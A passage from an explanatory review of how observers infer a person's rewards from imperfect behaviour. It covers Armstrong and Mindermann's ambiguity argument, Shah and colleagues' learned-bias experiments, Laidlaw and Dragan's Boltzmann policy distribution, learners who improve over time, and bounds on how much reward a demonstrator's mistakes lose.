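The sixth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how detailed human biases are. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the policy already includes this behaviour, so a reasonable pair needs extra information only to specify which parts are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that judgements about what counts as a mistake vary between cultures, between people and even within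 one person, and that no one has found a simple rule for making them. This makes the conjecture plausible, though a good general theory of human error could still refute it.

Even such a theory would not be enough, because opposite rewards can explain the same behaviour. Someone who perfectly maximises r behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimises −r. More generally, reversing the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program. An observer who relies on simplicity therefore has little reason to think that people want what they seem to pursue, rather than that they want the opposite and always fail to get it.

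The Boltzmann model has the same ambiguity. In a single choice, a beta of 1 with rewards of 2 and 0 gives the same probabilities as a beta of −1 with rewards of −2 and 0. Observers avoid this by assuming beta is positive. Unlike with potential shaping, watching the person in more environments would not help, because the two explanations give the same probabilities in every environment.

Acting on the inferred reward could have severe consequences. If every reward remains possible, then for any policy an observer adopts on the person's behalf, some reward exists under which that policy loses at least half as much as the worst possible choice could.

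### What the observer has to add

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs, not drawn from observed behaviour, about what people want or what counts as reasonable. People who judge each other's motives must already share some of these assumptions. One is that beta is positive, which is hard to object to when applied to most people on most tasks.

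An observer could also use evidence other than behaviour. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob is playing confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand. Finding that Alice's reasoning involved calculating the odds from the cards would support the first explanation. But the observer would need to know which parts of her reasoning represented the cards and which represented Bob, and that is much harder to work out in a brain than in a labelled computer program.

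Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two other sets of assumptions. Both include the strong assumption that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, though people may have special habits for particular tasks. The first set adds that the observer knows the reward in some tasks, and so can learn from those tasks how the person plans before inferring rewards elsewhere. The second adds only that people are close to optimal.

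They represented the planner as a neural network and simulated 12 demonstrators on 14-by-14 grids. Six were an optimal agent and five biased ones, including naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. The other six were the same agents with Boltzmann noise. Each method used 8,000 demonstrations. In the first, the observer knew the rewards for 7,000 of them. In the second, the network first learned to imitate simulated optimal agents, and then training adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. The table shows how much true reward an agent would earn by planning optimally for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

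| What the observer assumes | Average of 12 | Optimal | Naive | Naive with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator is optimal (network) | 67.0 | 87.3 | 86.4 | 52.8 |
| Demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational (network) | 79.7 | 73.9 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| Some rewards are known | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 98.5 |
| Demonstrator is close to optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 | 87.5 | 75.8 |
| Nothing about optimality | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
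| Demonstrator is near-optimal (exact calculation) | 71.9 | 98.1 | 96.1 | 47.7 |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming a fixed one. Joint learning was almost useless without the initial imitation of optimal agents, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest.

In the last row, however, an exact calculation that wrongly treated the naive demonstrator as near-optimal still did better than either learned network. So for noise-free demonstrators, the errors from using a network did more harm than ignoring the bias. The exact calculation failed badly when demonstrators were noisy, so it isn't a good general solution either. When the observer knew some of the rewards, adding noise raised the score for five of the six kinds of demonstrator, which fits Chan and colleagues' finding that imperfect behaviour can be more informative.

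Shah and colleagues conclude that observers should combine flexible methods with existing knowledge of human biases, at least until learned planners improve. Lerner's state-dependent beta is a modest step in this direction, since fitting it shows where a person is careless but not which mistakes they tend to make.

### A random choice of policy

A different approach keeps the exponential but applies it to policies. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, assume that each person has a policy π, drawn at random with probability density

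p(π) ∝ exp(beta × J(π))

where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but a person who has a bad policy will keep following it.

In Laidlaw and Dragan's example, a commuter can take one of three routes to work. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. If the observer already knows the reward, a soft-optimal model gives the same prediction for the fifth day as for the first, because its action probabilities depend only on the current state. Under Laidlaw and Dragan's model, each day's choice is evidence about the commuter's policy, so the observer comes to expect route A.

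The prediction also depends on the weight each policy has before reward is considered. In their experiments, Laidlaw and Dragan give more weight to policies that nearly always make the same choice in a given state. Suppose there are only two routes, beta is 1, and always taking B is worth 1 more in total than always taking A. With their weighting, the predicted probability of taking A is 33% on the first day, 79% after one day of A, and 95% after four days of A.

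They tested the model on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. An ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The new model, which learned about each player only during a game of less than three minutes, did nearly as well as a network trained on recordings of other people's games. Programs trained with the new model also cooperated better with a simulated human player than programs trained with the ordinary one. Surprisingly, giving these programs a record of the player's earlier actions made little difference.

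In all these tests, the reward was known, and Laidlaw and Dragan leave reward inference to future work. The two-route example suggests that repeated choices would be weaker evidence about the reward than under a model that treats each choice as separate. Suppose an observer believes that the routes' total rewards differ by 1 but doesn't know which route is better. After four days of route A, the odds that A is better are about 2.5 to 1, and they never exceed 2.7 to 1, however long the habit lasts. If each day were a separate Boltzmann choice with a reward gap of 1, the odds after four days would be 55 to 1 and would keep growing.

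Laidlaw and Dragan's model therefore keeps the observer from mistaking a habit for a strong preference. But it also makes someone who takes route A every day because they love it hard to distinguish from someone who has never thought about the choice. To tell them apart, the observer would need to see how they behave in other situations, or which route they choose when the difference between the routes grows.

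### Demonstrators who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone discover what they like, such as a film viewer trying different genres. The observer sees the viewer's choices but not the rewards the viewer experiences.

They first assume only that the viewer learns well enough for the average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, to eventually approach zero. The observer can then simply guess that the viewer's latest choice is the best one. In a task with a single state, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the viewer's. With many states, the observer applies this rule separately in each state, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

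The observer can't learn much else. A viewer who settles on thrillers may never reveal whether comedies are better than westerns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any method of estimating the rewards, there is some viewer for whom the total error grows in proportion to the number of choices, so the average error per choice never shrinks to zero.

They then assume that the viewer is Boltzmann-rational according to their current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates converge to the true rewards. The observer counts how often the viewer has made each choice and takes logarithms, as if the viewer had known the true rewards from the start. Early mistakes distort the counts, but their share shrinks as the viewer makes more choices. Suppose the true rewards of two genres differ by 1 and the temperature is 1. The viewer picks each genre half the time for the first 100 films,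 then picks the better one 73% of the time. The expected counts imply a gap of 0.89 after 1,000 films and 0.99 after 10,000.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error approaches zero if the observer knows the sum of the rewards, which fixes their level. They leave open whether an observer of this kind of learner can also guarantee good predictions of the policy. Both kinds of learner eventually stop making systematic mistakes, so these results don't cover someone like Alice, who might procrastinate over every report she writes.

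### A limit on mistakes instead of a model of them

An observer can also assume a limit on how much reward a demonstrator's mistakes lose, without modelling how the mistakes happen. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, each demonstrator has a number ε, the most by which their expected reward falls short of the best possible. The observer keeps every reward that satisfies this bound for all demonstrators, who are assumed to share the same reward. Each demonstrator adds linear constraints, so the set of remaining rewards can shrink but not grow.

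Suppose one commuter takes route A on 80% of days and loses at most 0.4 a day on average. If B is better, the commuter loses 80% of the gap on average, so B can be better by at most 0.5. If A is better, the commuter loses 20% of the gap, so A can be better by at most 2. A Boltzmann observer at temperature 1 would infer that A is better by 1.4, but the limit on the loss doesn't even settle which route is better. A second commuter takes A on 20% of days and loses at most 0.05 a day. Together, the two limits imply that A is better by at most 0.06 or B is better by at most 0.25.

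The paper proves two results about how close this method comes to the rewards that make the true optimal policy optimal. The first applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small average ε. The second requires the demonstrators' mistakes to be varied enough that each seriously wrong reward conflicts with at least one demonstrator's limit, but no demonstrator has to be near-optimal. Unlike methods that rank demonstrators from worst to best, this method can also learn from demonstrators who are equally good but specialise in different tasks.

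A limit on losses is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. A tight enough limit rules out the possibility that a person wants the opposite of what they pursue, because such a person would lose a great deal. It also allows for any pattern of mistakes, including procrastination. But it never excludes a constant reward, so the observer has to add a further preference to avoid this answer.

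The limits must also be correct, but it is hard to know how much someone loses before knowing what they want. If B is really better by 1, the first commuter loses 0.8 a day and the second loses 0.2, so both limits are too low. The true reward is then outside the set, but many other rewards still satisfy both limits, so the observer has no sign that anything is wrong.
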